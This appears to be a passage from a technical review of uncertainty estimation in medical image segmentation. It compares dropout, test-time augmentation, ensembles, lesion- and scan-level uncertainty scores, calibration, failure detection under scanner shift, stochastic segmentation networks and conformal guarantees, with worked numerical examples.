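Smith and Ferrie provide a check from outside medicine with more varied networks, using three architectures and three random seeds. They compared 39 configurations of dropout, augmentation and earlier video frames, alone and combined, with up to 20 predictions per image. They tested these on real street photographs and scenes from a computer game, and reported each result relative to the best achievable with one ordinary pass.

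Smith and Ferrie's failure-detection test measures whether uncertainty is higher for images that the network segments badly, so it scores whole images, not pixels. When the network only had to assign each pixel a class, repeated passes generally improved on a single pass, and Smith and Ferrie agree with Kahl and colleagues that augmentation is a simple and effective default. When the network also had to separate individual objects, such as two adjacent cars, a single pass was often the best choice. Across all their tests, results with repeated passes ranged from about 100 per cent worse to about 75 per cent better than with a single pass, and no combination of dataset and architecture gave a consistent improvement.

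The study's design limits what it can add about dropout in two ways. Dropout acted in only one component of the network, at a rate of 0.1, and Maganti and Gowda's results show how much such a choice can matter. Smith and Ferrie also picked the best uncertainty measure for each configuration, from 11 measures for repeated passes and six for the single pass. Repeated passes therefore had more chances to do well by luck, which makes the cases in which the single pass did better more convincing.

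### Equal passes and equal time

The same number of passes can require different amounts of computation. In Maganti's timings, six augmented passes took 0.86 seconds per image and 30 dropout passes took 2.65 seconds, or about 0.14 and 0.09 seconds per pass. An ordinary pass took 0.08 seconds. The dropout passes ran in batches of five, which probably accounts for some of the difference. Six augmented passes took as long as about 10 dropout passes, or 18 by the faster timings in the paper's other experiment.

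Dropout still does worse than test-time augmentation on skin lesions and polyps when the two are compared at equal running time instead of equal passes, since even 50 dropout passes were not enough to match augmentation. On retinal vessels, the gap at equal passes was at most 0.019, and a few extra dropout passes could remove most of it. An ensemble of five networks needs about as many passes as six-fold augmentation but five times as much training, and it did better than augmentation on only two of the four datasets.

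For CT and MRI, there is less evidence comparing the methods with equal computation. Maganti and Gowda's images are all flat colour photographs, so the remaining evidence is Wang and colleagues' error curves and Kahl and colleagues' lung nodule results, which compare 16 augmented passes with 10 dropout passes. In both, augmentation does better than dropout or at least as well on most tasks. For an existing network, it makes sense to compute the entropy of one ordinary pass first, then test on labelled scans whether a few exact flips find more of the errors. Dropout is worth its longer running time mainly where flips are unsuitable, as with organs that have a left and a right, or where the network already has dropout in its deeper layers.

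## How voxel maps become scores for lesions and whole scans

Most decisions about a scan concern a lesion or the whole scan rather than a single voxel. A neurologist following a patient with multiple sclerosis, for example, counts lesions. Zenk, Zimmerer and colleagues (2024), in *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation*, point out that wherever a failure occurs, someone must decide whether to keep or reject the whole segmentation before using it for a volume measurement or a radiotherapy plan. These decisions require one uncertainty score per lesion or scan, and the method of combining voxel values into that score can matter as much as the method of producing them.

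### Why adding up uncertainty measures size

Summing uncertainty over voxels gives large objects higher scores, because uncertain voxels lie mostly along borders and large objects have more border. For example, a network might segment two cube-shaped tumours, 10 and 20 voxels wide, equally well, with a Dice score of 0.90 for each. Suppose the outermost layer of voxels in each predicted mask has an uncertainty of 0.5 and all other voxels have 0. That layer has 10³ − 8³ = 488 voxels in the small cube and 20³ − 18³ = 2,168 in the large one. The sums are 244 and 1,084, so the large tumour looks more than four times as uncertain. Averaging over the whole scan leaves this ratio unchanged, because it divides both sums by the same number.

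| Score | Small cube | Large cube |
|---|---|---|
| Sum over the scan | 244 | 1,084 |
| Mean over the predicted object | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| Mean without the border voxels | 0 | 0 |
| Most uncertain patch of 4 × 4 × 4 voxels | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Sum divided by the number of border voxels | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Taking the mean over the predicted object reverses the bias, so small objects score higher because they have more border relative to their volume. Leaving out the border removes the bias, but the score then misses a border in the wrong place, and a lesion of five voxels has no voxels left to score. The patch score is the highest average uncertainty in any small block of the scan. It is alike for the two cubes because the block is small compared with both, but one noisy spot can determine the score for a whole scan. Dividing the summed uncertainty by the number of border voxels also gives the cubes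 similar scores, and the result still rises if the uncertain band gets wider.

### Comparing the masks from different passes

Roy and colleagues proposed scores that skip the voxel map. They turn each pass into a mask of the structure and measure how much the masks differ. One score is the coefficient of variation of the structure's volume, which Wang and colleagues also define for test-time augmentation. Another, the mean pairwise Dice score, compares every pair of masks:

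mean pairwise Dice = 2/(T(T − 1)) · Σ_{s<t} Dice(S_s, S_t)

S_t is the mask from pass t, and a high value means that the passes agree.

Suppose six voxels lie in a row and three passes mark voxels 1–4, 1–5 and 1–6. The volumes are 4, 5 and 6, with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.82, so the coefficient of variation is 0.82/5, or 0.16. The three pairs of passes have Dice scores of 8/9, 8/10 and 10/11, which average 0.87.

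Suppose the passes mark voxels 1–4, 2–5 and 3–6 instead. Every volume is 4, so the coefficient of variation is 0, as it would be for identical masks. The pairwise Dice scores are 6/8, 4/8 and 6/8, with a mean of 0.67. The coefficient of variation is a reasonable score for someone who only needs a volume, but it cannot detect changes in a structure's predicted position between passes.

Roy and colleagues also divide the number of voxels that every pass marks by the number that at least one pass marks. This intersection over union is 4/6 in the first example and 2/6 in the second. Adding a pass can lower this ratio but never raise it, so values from different numbers of passes are not comparable.

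Pairwise Dice also depends on object size. If a border shifts by one voxel between passes, the score falls further for a small object than for a large one. The true Dice score is affected by border errors in the same way, so this dependence helps when the goal is to predict true Dice.

### Early tests on lesions and brain structures

Nair, Precup and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring Uncertainty Measures in Deep Networks for Multiple Sclerosis Lesion Detection*, used Monte Carlo dropout to score the uncertainty of individual lesions. Their data came from a clinical trial with 1,064 patients, and they tested on 251 scans with 10 passes each. At each voxel, they computed the variance across passes, predictive entropy, mutual information and a learned noise variance. The score for a lesion was the sum of the logarithms of its voxel uncertainties, rescaled to between 0 and 1.

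Excluding even just the most uncertain 2 per cent of lesions improved detection among the rest. The benefit came from small lesions of 3 to 10 voxels, which made up 40 per cent of the total and were the hardest for the network. For larger lesions, filtering made the results slightly worse because the network made few mistakes on them, so the filter mostly removed correct detections. The choice among the four voxel uncertainty measures made little difference, because they all ranked the lesions in much the same order.

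The log-sum may explain that agreement. The logarithm of a number below 1 is negative, so each additional voxel lowers the total. If every voxel has an uncertainty of 0.5, a lesion of 5 voxels gets −3.5 and one of 100 voxels gets −69, which makes the large lesion look far more certain. Nair and colleagues justify the sum by treating neighbouring voxels as independent pieces of evidence for a lesion, but the network predicts neighbours from largely the same part of the image. Their filter works partly by removing small lesions. The improvement within the small group is better evidence that the uncertainty itself helps, although even there a lesion of 10 voxels has an advantage over one of 3. Ranking the lesions by size alone would be an informative control.

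Later work on the same disease moved away from summing voxel values. *Beyond Voxel Prediction Uncertainty* (2022) treats each lesion as a graph of connected voxels and trains a second network to score the lesion from the dropout output. *Interpretability of Uncertainty* (2024) compares each predicted lesion with the corresponding lesion in every sampled prediction. It cites earlier evidence that such scores capture detection errors better than combined voxel values do.

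Roy and colleagues tested their dropout-based scores on four groups of brain scans. Only the first group came from the same collection as the manually labelled training scans. The table gives each score's correlation with the true Dice score, with each structure in each scan as a separate data point.

| Test scans | Mean Dice | Mean voxel entropy | Coefficient of variation | Pairwise Dice | Intersection over union |
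|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same collection (15) | 0.88 | −0.85 | −0.81 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Alzheimer's patients and controls (29) | 0.83 | −0.72 | −0.71 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Children (13) | 0.81 | −0.84 | −0.86 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Low resolution and contrast (18) | 0.81 | −0.76 | −0.76 | 0.80 | 0.84 |

The two overlap scores did best on all four groups. The correlations are high, but some structures are harder to segment than others in every scan, and that alone would produce a correlation when all structures are pooled. A clinic would want to know whether the score identifies the scan in which the hippocampus was segmented badly, which is a harder test. None of the real scans had a Dice score below 0.5, so the study also had no true failures to detect.

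The intersection over union was close to the Dice score, with an average error between 0.02 and 0.07, until Roy and colleagues added heavy noise to the images. At the second-highest noise level, the mean Dice score was 0.69 and the mean intersection over union was 0.58, but the average error for a single structure had grown to 0.26. The intersection over union still fell when the segmentation got worse, so it could be used to flag poor segmentations, but no longer to estimate the Dice score.

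They also used the scores to give reliable segmentations more weight in group studies. In 1,112 scans of people with and without autism, the weighted analysis found the same links between brain volumes and autism as an earlier large study, while the unweighted analysis found only the link with the amygdala. In a smaller comparison with manual masks, they conclude that weighting improved the estimated effect of Alzheimer's disease for every structure, but for the lateral ventricles, the unweighted estimate (−0.372) was closer to the estimate from manual masks (−0.368) than the weighted ones were (−0.376 to −0.423).

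### Calibration over a dataset and for one patient

A voxel map can be well calibrated over a whole test set but misleading for most of the patients in it. For example, two patients might have the same number of voxels, all with a confidence of 0.7, while the network is right on 80 per cent of the first patient's voxels and 60 per cent of the second's. Across both patients, confidence and accuracy are both 0.7, so the ECE is zero, even though the confidence is off by 0.1 for each patient.

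Jungo and Reyes (2019), in *Assessing Reliability and Challenges of Uncertainty Estimations for Medical Image Segmentation*, found that networks were well calibrated over whole datasets but often miscalibrated on individual cases, both in MRI scans of brain tumours and in photographs of skin lesions. The networks were underconfident for about 28 per cent of brain tumour patients and overconfident for 32 per cent. For skin lesions, the figures were 46 and 18 per cent. Dropout, ensembles and a single ordinary pass mostly gave the same result for a given patient, so changing the method would not have helped much.

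The follow-up by Jungo and colleagues covered three overlapping tumour regions in 160 test patients. For each region, predictions were well calibrated in fewer than 40 per cent of patients. They also measured how well the uncertain voxels overlapped with the wrong ones, again using a Dice score. For the whole tumour, the score was 0.427 with one ordinary pass, 0.433 with the same network's dropout left on, and 0.436 with an ensemble of ten. Because the overlap was so low, they advise against using uncertainty to correct voxels automatically.

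The two studies disagree about scores for whole patients. The 2019 paper concludes that combined voxel values are not reliable enough to detect failed segmentations, but it inferred this from the voxel results without testing any combined score. The 2020 paper tested combined scores, counting a segmentation as failed if its Dice score was below the average agreement between human raters. Mean uncertainty was little better than guessing. For the enhancing part of the tumour it was worse than guessing, because more uncertainty went with better segmentations. Size could explain this, as a larger region has more border and usually a higher Dice score.

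The best approach measured 102 features of the uncertain region's shape and texture and trained a model to predict the Dice score from them. One of the two most useful features was the region's roundness. A good segmentation leaves only a thin rim of uncertain voxels, which is far from round, while a thick lump suggests a problem with the segmentation. So although the voxel values were poorly calibrated, they held useful information about the patient that the plain average had discarded.

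Jungo and colleagues also trained dropout networks on datasets of different sizes and found that calibration was worst with few training scans and improved as they added more. They call this troublesome. A hospital with few labelled scans would have the most segmentation errors to find, but its uncertainty maps would be the least trustworthy.

### A competition for uncertainty maps

*QU-BraTS* (2021) describes a competition that scored voxel maps by their usefulness for review. Fourteen teams segmented brain tumours in 166 test patients and gave every voxel an uncertainty from 0 to 100. The organisers removed all voxels with an uncertainty above a threshold, as if handing them to a clinician, and calculated the Dice score on the rest. They repeated this at lower and lower thresholds.

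Removing wrong voxels raises the Dice score, but a team could achieve that by marking nearly everything as uncertain. The rule therefore also counts the fraction of correct tumour voxels and the fraction of correct background voxels that the threshold removes:

score = (A_Dice + (1 − A_tumour) + (1 − A_background))/3

Each A is the area under a curve across thresholds, which amounts to an average.

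Suppose a segmentation has 100 correct tumour voxels, 20 false positives and 10 false negatives, for a Dice score of 200/230, or 0.87. Filtering at one uncertainty threshold removes 12 of the false positives, 6 of the false negatives, 10 correct tumour voxels and 1 per cent of the correct background. The Dice score rises to 180/192, or 0.94. Averaging this with the fractions of correct tumour and background voxels kept, the threshold contributes (0.94 + 0.90 + 0.99)/3 = 0.94 to the score. A map with zero uncertainty would remove nothing and contribute (0.87 + 1 + 1)/3 = 0.96. A map can therefore score lower than one with zero uncertainty even when it flags 60 per cent of the errors.

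The winning team similarly found that it scored better by treating every voxel it had labelled as tumour as certain and assigning uncertainty only to the background. In one example, the map never flagged healthy tissue that the network had wrongly marked as tumour. *QU-BraTS* acknowledges that this would be a problem in practice and the rule needs improvement.

One team combined dropout and augmentation in 20 passes and tied for fifth place, though it ranked last in segmentation. Because each team used its own segmentation network, the ranking is weak evidence about the uncertainty methods. In a separate test with one type of network, the organisers compared methods including dropout, ensembles and a single pass, and found that none was clearly best.

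### Finding failed segmentations

Zenk and colleagues ran the most thorough comparison of scores for whole scans. They used MRI scans of brain tumours, the heart and the prostate, and CT scans of kidney tumours and Covid-19 lung lesions. Most test sets included a realistic shift, such as a new scanner manufacturer or hospital. They defined a scan's risk as 1 minus its Dice score, calculated the average risk of the most confident scans, and averaged the result over every possible number of scans kept. This measure is lower when the masks are better overall and when the scans with better masks get higher confidence scores.

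If four scans have risks of 0.05, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.70, a perfect ranking orders them from lowest risk to highest. The average risk of the scans kept is then 0.05 for one scan, 0.075 for two, 0.117 for three and 0.263 for all four. The mean of these four averages is 0.13. If the failed scan, with a risk of 0.70, is ranked first and the others stay in order, the mean is 0.41.

Mean pairwise Dice between five separately trained networks was the best score overall. The same score computed from dropout passes, usually 10, was a close second, and this order was consistent across the datasets. On the kidney tumours and the Covid-19 lesions, scans kept using the ensemble score had a mean Dice more than 0.1 higher, averaged over all thresholds, than scans kept using the mean entropy of one ordinary pass.

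The plain mean was usually one of the worst scores built from voxel maps. Leaving out the border or using the most uncertain patch brought small gains, and which was better depended on the dataset, as Kahl and colleagues had found. Models trained to predict the Dice score did well on most datasets but failed badly on the prostate dataset, which had only 26 scans for training and validation. Five simple features, including the mask's size and number of separate pieces, worked at least as well as the elaborate shape and texture features that Jungo and colleagues had preferred.

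A detector of unfamiliar images was the best method on most datasets at recognising shifted scans, but it was not among the best at finding failures. Networks segment many scans from a new hospital well and some familiar ones badly. Pairwise Dice also missed a failure on one kidney scan, where the five networks agreed on a kidney that was not there.

This is good evidence for choosing pairwise Dice over an average of voxel values when T masks are available. The evidence is only indirect when the masks come from test-time augmentation, which Zenk and colleagues did not include. The formula works for any set of masks, but transformations that swap left and right organs would lower the score for reasons unrelated to segmentation quality.

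### Measurements that should stay the same on a second scan

Damiano and colleagues used the passes to decide which part of an organ to measure. Radiomics computes many numerical features of a region, such as its shape, brightness and texture, and these often change when the same person is scanned again. Ten people, five with chronic kidney disease, had five MRI scans each and got off the table between scans to be repositioned. For each scan, the researchers ran 50 passes of dropout or augmentation and kept only the voxels that a certain share of the passes labelled as kidney. They counted a feature as repeatable if its intraclass correlation was at least 0.8, meaning that it varied little between scans of one person compared with how much it varied between people.

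| Region measured | Repeatable features out of 105 |
|---|---|
| Manual outline | 24 |
| One ordinary pass | 49 |
| Dropout | 64 |
| Augmentation | 59 to 61 |
| Dropout, trained to avoid overconfident errors | 70 |
| Augmentation, trained to avoid overconfident errors | 56 |

More than half of the rise from 24 to 70 highlighted in the paper's summary comes from replacing the manual outline with an ordinary network. The passes account for the rest, from 49 to 70. Even that gain is probably optimistic, because Damiano and colleagues chose the share of passes that gave the most stable features on the same ten people.

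The best method kept a voxel only if every pass included it. This keeps the core of the kidney and removes the edge, where small changes in position matter most. Texture and brightness features became more repeatable, while shape features, which include volume, became slightly less so. Trimming a voxel or two from the edge of an ordinary mask might work as well, and would be a useful comparison. The extra stability did not significantly improve a classifier for kidney disease, though kidney shape already separated the two groups almost perfectly.

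### Evidence from clinical use

No reader studies or clinical deployments from 2025 or 2026 appear to measure how much time these uncertainty estimates save or how many errors they help people catch. In the closest work, *Automated error localisation and correction techniques for deep-learning-based segmentation of 3D MRI*, Ruckli, Roesler and colleagues (2026) simulated the reader. They segmented hip cartilage and the labrum, the rim of tissue around the socket, and averaged uncertainty over supervoxels, which are small groups of neighbouring voxels with similar brightness. A risk score combined each group's uncertainty with its effect on measurements such as cartilage volume, so doubtful regions that did not affect the result ranked lower.

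On the test scans with below-average segmentations, the measurements were off by 8.0 per cent on average. Correcting the 10 riskiest supervoxels voxel by voxel reduced this error to 5.9 per cent, and correcting 50 reduced it to 2.3 per cent. Switching whole supervoxels to one label, which would take a person much less work, reduced the error to 3.8 per cent after 50 corrections.

In this study, Ruckli and colleagues estimated uncertainty with an ensemble of five networks. They also tried dropout, with and without flipped copies of the scan. A low dropout rate combined with flips improved calibration against the manual masks, but not for the larger errors that a reader would correct. The flips also took about eight times as long, and the team kept the plain ensemble.

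The simulated corrections came from the reference mask, as they did for the review budgets that Maganti and Gowda tested. A trial would have to time real readers on the same kind of scans with and without the map, and count the errors that remain in unmarked regions as well as highlighted ones.

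## Which errors and ambiguities repeated passes miss

Monte Carlo dropout and test-time augmentation both reuse the weights from a single training run. If the network did not learn to recognise some kind of lesion in that run, every pass can make the same mistake, and the disagreement between passes will not show it.

### Errors that every pass shares

Suppose a scan contains a small tumour, and the network gives each of its voxels a foreground probability of 0.01 in all 20 passes.

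| Measure | Missed tumour | Largest possible value |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive entropy | 0.056 | 0.693 |
| Expected entropy | 0.056 | 0.693 |
| Mutual information | 0 | 0.693 |
| Variance across passes | 0 | 0.25 |
| Vote entropy | 0 | 0.693 |

A thousand such passes would give the same values. Lesion scores don't help either, because the network has predicted no lesion to score, and pairwise Dice would show perfect agreement among 20 empty masks. If one pass gives a probability of 0.60 while the other 19 give 0.01, predictive entropy triples to 0.17. An ensemble is more likely to produce such an outlier because its networks train separately, but they can also share an error. Zenk and colleagues' five networks all marked a kidney that was not there.

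A high error-detection AUROC does not rule out such errors. Suppose the scan also has a million correctly labelled voxels, of which 985,000 are easy background with an entropy of 0.001 and 15,000 lie along the edge of another tumour with an entropy of 0.3. The missed tumour's voxels are more uncertain than 98.5 per cent of the correct ones, so the AUROC is 0.985. But a reader who starts with the most uncertain voxels must check 15,000 correct ones before reaching the missed tumour.

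Wong and colleagues found a similar pattern in 126 patients with glioma, a type of brain tumour. They ran 20 dropout passes through each of two networks. Doctors judge whether treatment is working by looking at the enhancing tumour, the part that brightens after an injection of contrast agent.

| | SegResNet | U-Net |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC of predictive entropy | 0.977 | 0.975 |
| Whole-tumour Dice | 0.853 | 0.885 |
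| Enhancing-tumour Dice | 0.918 | 0.714 |
| Mean entropy for the enhancing tumour | 0.336 | 0.054 |

The networks are equal by AUROC, which Wong and colleagues report for each network but not for each tumour region. However, the U-Net was much worse on the enhancing tumour and had almost no uncertainty there. Its entropy was about the same for patients whose enhancing-tumour Dice was below 0.6 as for patients with good masks, so no entropy threshold could have identified the poor masks. The U-Net was also the network trained with dropout, as the Bayesian argument requires.

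They also report an ECE of 0.915 for this region, which is inconsistent with their calibration curve. The curve shows that about 40 per cent of the voxels in every bin were enhancing tumour, so the gap between predicted probability and observed frequency can be at most about 0.6. The flat curve alone shows poor calibration, since a voxel with a predicted probability of 0.9 was no more likely to be enhancing tumour than one with 0.1.

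The SegResNet's uncertainty was more useful. When Wong and colleagues sorted the patients by entropy, the median whole-tumour Dice was 0.925 in the least uncertain quarter and 0.835 in the most uncertain, so entropy is a reasonable way to decide which scans to check first. These figures may be optimistic because the SegResNet was pretrained, and its training set may have included some of the 126 patients. Its enhancing-tumour Dice of 0.918 is far above the 0.79 reported for it on an earlier edition of the same dataset, which would fit such an overlap.

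### How the training loss removes doubt

Some of this overconfidence can come from the loss. Suppose a share q of experts would mark a voxel, and the network gives it probability p. The average cross-entropy loss is

−q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

This is lowest at p = q, so the network does best by matching the experts' disagreement. Many segmentation networks train on the Dice loss instead, because it copes better with small structures in large images. For two classes, leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero, it is

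L = −2 Σ_i p_i y_i / (Σ_i p_i + Σ_i y_i)

where y_i is 1 if the expert marked voxel i and 0 otherwise. Let D be the current value of −L, a Dice score computed from probabilities, and B the denominator. Raising p_i changes D at the rate

(2/B)(y_i − D/2)

Averaged over experts, y_i becomes q, the fraction who would mark the voxel. If D is 0.9, raising p_i improves the score when q is above 0.45 and worsens it when q is below 0.45. Training therefore pushes p_i towards 1 for a voxel that 60 per cent of experts would mark, and towards 0 for one that 40 per cent would mark.

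Disagreement between passes is also hard to detect when the predicted probabilities are close to 0 or 1. If a dropout mask raises a logit by 2, a probability of 0.5 becomes 0.88, but a probability of 0.0001 becomes only 0.0007.

Mehrtash and colleagues tested the effect by training a U-Net 100 times with each loss on each of three MRI tasks. They measured calibration in boxes around the structures, which excluded most of the easy background. Besides ECE, they used the negative log-likelihood (NLL), the average of −ln p, where p is the predicted probability of the correct label. Lower values are better for both measures, and NLL penalises confident errors heavily.

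| Prediction | Brain tumours: ECE | Brain tumours: NLL | Prostate: ECE | Prostate: NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, one network | 8.1% | 0.52 | 8.1% | 0.40 |
| Dice loss, one network | 13.2% | 0.62 | 5.7% | 0.74 |
| Dice loss, 50 dropout passes | 9.0% | 1.14 | 5.2% | 0.48 |
| Dice loss, 50 networks | 3.7% | 0.31 | 2.0% | 0.15 |

The Dice loss produced better masks than cross-entropy, with Dice scores 0.08 to 0.13 higher on the three brain tumour regions. Mehrtash and colleagues conclude that cross-entropy gave better calibration on every task by both measures, but its ECE was worse on the prostate. They also conclude that dropout consistently improved the calibration of networks trained with the Dice loss, although it nearly doubled the NLL on brain tumours. The ensemble's advantage is clearer, and five networks, rather than 50, were enough to reduce the NLL by 62 per cent for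 brain tumours, 44 per cent for the heart and 66 per cent for the prostate.

These figures are for the Dice loss alone. nnU-Net trains on the sum of the Dice and cross-entropy losses, and the cross-entropy term should keep predicted probabilities from moving as close to 0 and 1.

Temperature scaling takes less computation but is only a partial remedy. Dividing activations by 2 raises the missed tumour's probability from 0.01 to 0.09 and its entropy from 0.056 to 0.31. It does the same to every healthy voxel with a probability of 0.01, so the tumour is no easier to distinguish from them.

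The right temperature also depends on what counts as an error. Ruckli and colleagues fitted one temperature on 15 hip scans. On those scans, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting all confidence bins equally, was 3.4 per cent when any departure from the manual mask counted as an error. The gap was 14.3 per cent when they ignored thin errors along the border and counted only larger failures. The network was then underconfident, because much of its uncertainty was at borders, where thin errors no longer counted.

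### Unfamiliar scanners and diseases

Repeated passes are especially likely to make the same error when the scan differs from the training data. Gonzalez, Gotkowski and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting when pre-trained nnU-Net models fail silently*, found inaccurate masks with low dropout uncertainty in chest CT scans from other institutions. The masks marked Covid-19 lesions, which form many scattered patches, so even a trained reader may not notice that a mask is wrong.

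The follow-up by González, Gotkowski and colleagues (2022), *Distance-based detection of out-of-distribution silent failures*, added test-time augmentation and more kinds of shift. The team trained nnU-Net on 160 Covid-19 scans, then ran 10 passes with dropout or eight on flipped inputs. Each scan's score was the standard deviation across passes, averaged over all voxels. The table gives the AUROC for telling shifted scans from familiar ones.

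| Shifted scans | One pass, highest class probability | Dropout | Augmentation | Feature distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two other public Covid-19 collections | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.96 |
| Covid-19 patients at another hospital | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Other lung diseases at that hospital | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Familiar scans with artificial artefacts | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.63 | 0.83 |
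| Scans made for spleen segmentation | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.96 |

Test-time augmentation did well at flagging scans that showed unfamiliar diseases or the wrong part of the body, but neither method was reliable on the two public collections. With a threshold chosen to accept 95 per cent of the training scans, Monte Carlo dropout accepted 79 per cent of the scans in those collections as familiar, and augmentation accepted 77 per cent.

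The dropout result for artefacts is far below chance, so damaged scans usually had lower uncertainty than the originals. This kind of failure got worse with more passes on MRI scans of the hippocampus from other collections, where dropout's AUROC fell from 0.40 with 10 passes to 0.12 with 100. Augmentation and a single ordinary pass both reached 1.0 on those scans. Averaging uncertainty over the whole scan may partly explain the failure, since a network that finds less lesion in a damaged scan also has a smaller uncertain border contributing to the average. A score adjusted for the size of the segmented region might have done better.

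Feature distance, the method that González and colleagues propose, looks inside the network instead of at its output. It takes the features z at the end of the encoder and fits a bell curve to their values in the training scans, with mean μ and covariance Σ. The score for a new scan is

(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

A deviation of 5 adds 25 to the score if the feature's variance is 1, but only 0.25 if the variance is 100. The score needs only one pass and can detect unusual features even when a wrong output has high confidence. However, it also flagged many unfamiliar scans that the network had segmented well and missed bad masks on familiar scans, so González and colleagues recommend using it alongside uncertainty estimates.

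In a newer study, Christensen and colleagues trained models on retinal photographs from one camera and tested them on 271 from two others. They also added blur, noise and contrast changes to CT slices and simulated scanner artefacts in MRI. Ensembles detected the images from new cameras and the altered scans much better than the other approaches, including dropout, whose sampled networks tend to give nearly the same prediction. The camera change is a more realistic test than artificial blur or noise, which alters one property of an image at a time.

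High average entropy was also a useful warning sign in Mehrtash and colleagues' prostate ensemble. Most of the badly segmented scans with high average entropy came from patients scanned with a coil inside the rectum, which none of the training scans had used. But the ensemble had 50 networks, so this result is only weak evidence of what repeated passes through one network would detect.

### Voxels that change together

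Even a perfectly calibrated map leaves out part of the ambiguity. *Stochastic Segmentation Networks* (Monteiro, Pawlowski and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a line of 21 pixels. The first seven are always foreground and the last seven always background. The middle seven are all foreground in one valid mask and all background in the other, and the two masks are equally likely. Similarly, two radiologists may agree about a lesion but disagree about whether the shadow next to it is part of it.

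The correct probability for each middle pixel is 0.5, and a voxelwise map contains only such per-pixel probabilities. If we label those pixels independently, the chance of producing one of the two valid masks is 2/2⁷, or 1 in 64. The volume should be either 7 or 14 pixels, with a standard deviation of 3.5. Independent labels instead give volumes clustered around 10.5 pixels, a value neither radiologist would accept, with a standard deviation of 1.3, so the volume looks more certain than it is.

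Separate passes contain information about which voxels change together, and averaging them discards it. Keeping the passes only partly solves the problem, because dropout training does not make individual passes reproduce the experts' alternative segmentations. A network that has learned 0.5 for the middle pixels may give each of them about 0.5 in every pass, and thresholding then turns tiny differences into arbitrary segmentation masks. Kohl, Romera-Paredes and colleagues make the same criticism of dropout samples in *A Probabilistic U-Net for Segmentation of Ambiguous Images* (2018), and train a network to generate whole segmentation masks instead.

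The Probabilistic U-Net draws a short list of random numbers for each mask (six worked best), with means and variances predicted from the image. It attaches the same list to every pixel's features just before the output, so one draw can add or remove an entire lesion. During training, a second network takes both the image and the expert's mask and learns which numbers correspond to that mask. A penalty keeps these numbers close to those predicted from the image alone. Only the last few layers have to run again for each new mask.

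Stochastic segmentation networks, which Monteiro and colleagues introduced, put a bell curve on the activations of all pixels jointly. Its covariance is

Σ = PPᵀ + D

Each column of P describes a group of pixels whose activations vary together, and the diagonal matrix D adds independent noise to each pixel. With one activation per pixel, the full covariance of a 128 × 128 image has about 268 million entries, while ten columns and a diagonal have only about 180,000. The network produces P and D in one pass, and drawing masks then takes almost no computation.

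On the 21-pixel problem, the version with P reached a log-likelihood of −0.93, close to the best possible −0.69. The version with independent noise reached −4.87, about what seven independent coin tosses give. The difference was as clear on lung nodules with four experts' masks. Monteiro and colleagues compared generated masks S with expert masks Y using the generalised energy distance:

2E[d(S, Y)] − E[d(S, S′)] − E[d(Y, Y′)]

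Here d is 1 minus the intersection over union, and S′ and Y′ are second, independent draws. The distance is low when the generated masks resemble the experts' and vary about as much. It was 0.225 for the stochastic segmentation network, 0.252 for the Probabilistic U-Net and 0.607 for an ordinary U-Net. With independent noise it was 0.622, so the benefit came from modelling which pixels change together. *Flow Stochastic Segmentation Networks* (2025) extends the idea to more complicated dependence between pixels.

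These models work best when each training image has masks from several experts. When Monteiro and colleagues trained their network on one mask per image, the distance rose to 0.365. The models still depend on one training run, and they can generate 20 varied masks that all miss the same unfamiliar lesion.

### Whether the uncertainty helps in practice

Czolbe, Arnavaz and colleagues (2021), in *Is segmentation uncertainty useful?*, compared an ordinary U-Net, dropout, an ensemble of four networks and the Probabilistic U-Net on skin lesions and lung nodules. Entropy was significantly related to segmentation error for all four. The relation was weaker for dropout on skin lesions, where it was uncertain about many pixels it labelled correctly. On the nodules, median entropy was below 0.1 where the experts agreed and above 0.7 where they disagreed, on a scale from 0 to 1. The Probabilistic U-Net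 best reproduced the range of expert masks, but the ordinary U-Net was competitive with the rest at finding errors. The paper also shows a skin lesion with a confident but wrong mask, an error that a good average correlation can hide.

The uncertainty did not help in choosing images to label. Czolbe and colleagues started with 50 labelled images and added the 25 with the highest summed entropy in each of ten rounds. Adding random images reduced the test loss faster. Summed entropy tended to be higher for large lesions and for images on which the experts disagreed, and the network learned little from those images' conflicting labels. This is good evidence against using total uncertainty to choose images, but weaker evidence against using mutual information, which is meant to exclude ambiguity and gave Kahl and colleagues small gains on the same kind of nodules.

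### What conformal calibration can guarantee

None of these scores comes with a guarantee about errors on new scans. Conformal methods add one by using labelled scans that the network did not train on. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, show how to limit the average share of a tumour that a mask misses. The mask contains every voxel with a probability of at least 1 − λ, so raising λ enlarges it. For n calibration scans, let R(λ) be the average share missed. To keep this share below α on new scans, choose the smallest λ for which

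n/(n + 1) · R(λ) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α

With a target of 10 per cent, the average share missed on 99 calibration scans must be at most 9.1 per cent. The margin allows for the network missing the next tumour entirely. With the same target and 1,000 calibration images of bowel polyps, the average share missed on other polyp images was 9.87 per cent.

The probabilities can come from one pass or from the mean of 20, and the guarantee holds even if they are poorly calibrated. Poor probabilities lead to a larger mask with more healthy tissue in it. *Controlling False Positives in Image Segmentation via Conformal Prediction* (2025) instead shrinks the mask until the share of false positives is below a chosen limit with a chosen probability. This method also works with scores from any uncertainty method.

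Conformal methods can also put a range around the unknown Dice score of a new mask. *Conformal Performance Range Prediction for Segmentation Output Quality Control* (2024) tested ranges based on dropout, an ensemble and PHiSeg, another model that samples whole masks. With each method, the ranges contained the true score for at least 90 per cent of test images, as intended. Since all three met this target, the width of their ranges is a fair basis for choosing between them, and PHiSeg gave the narrowest.

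These guarantees hold on average over scans, not for each patient or voxel. A network that finds every tumour voxel in 90 patients and misses the tumour completely in 10 meets a 10 per cent limit. If the network assigns a missed tumour a probability of 0.01, the threshold would have to fall to 0.01 to include it, and the mask would then also include all healthy tissue with a probability of 0.01 or more.

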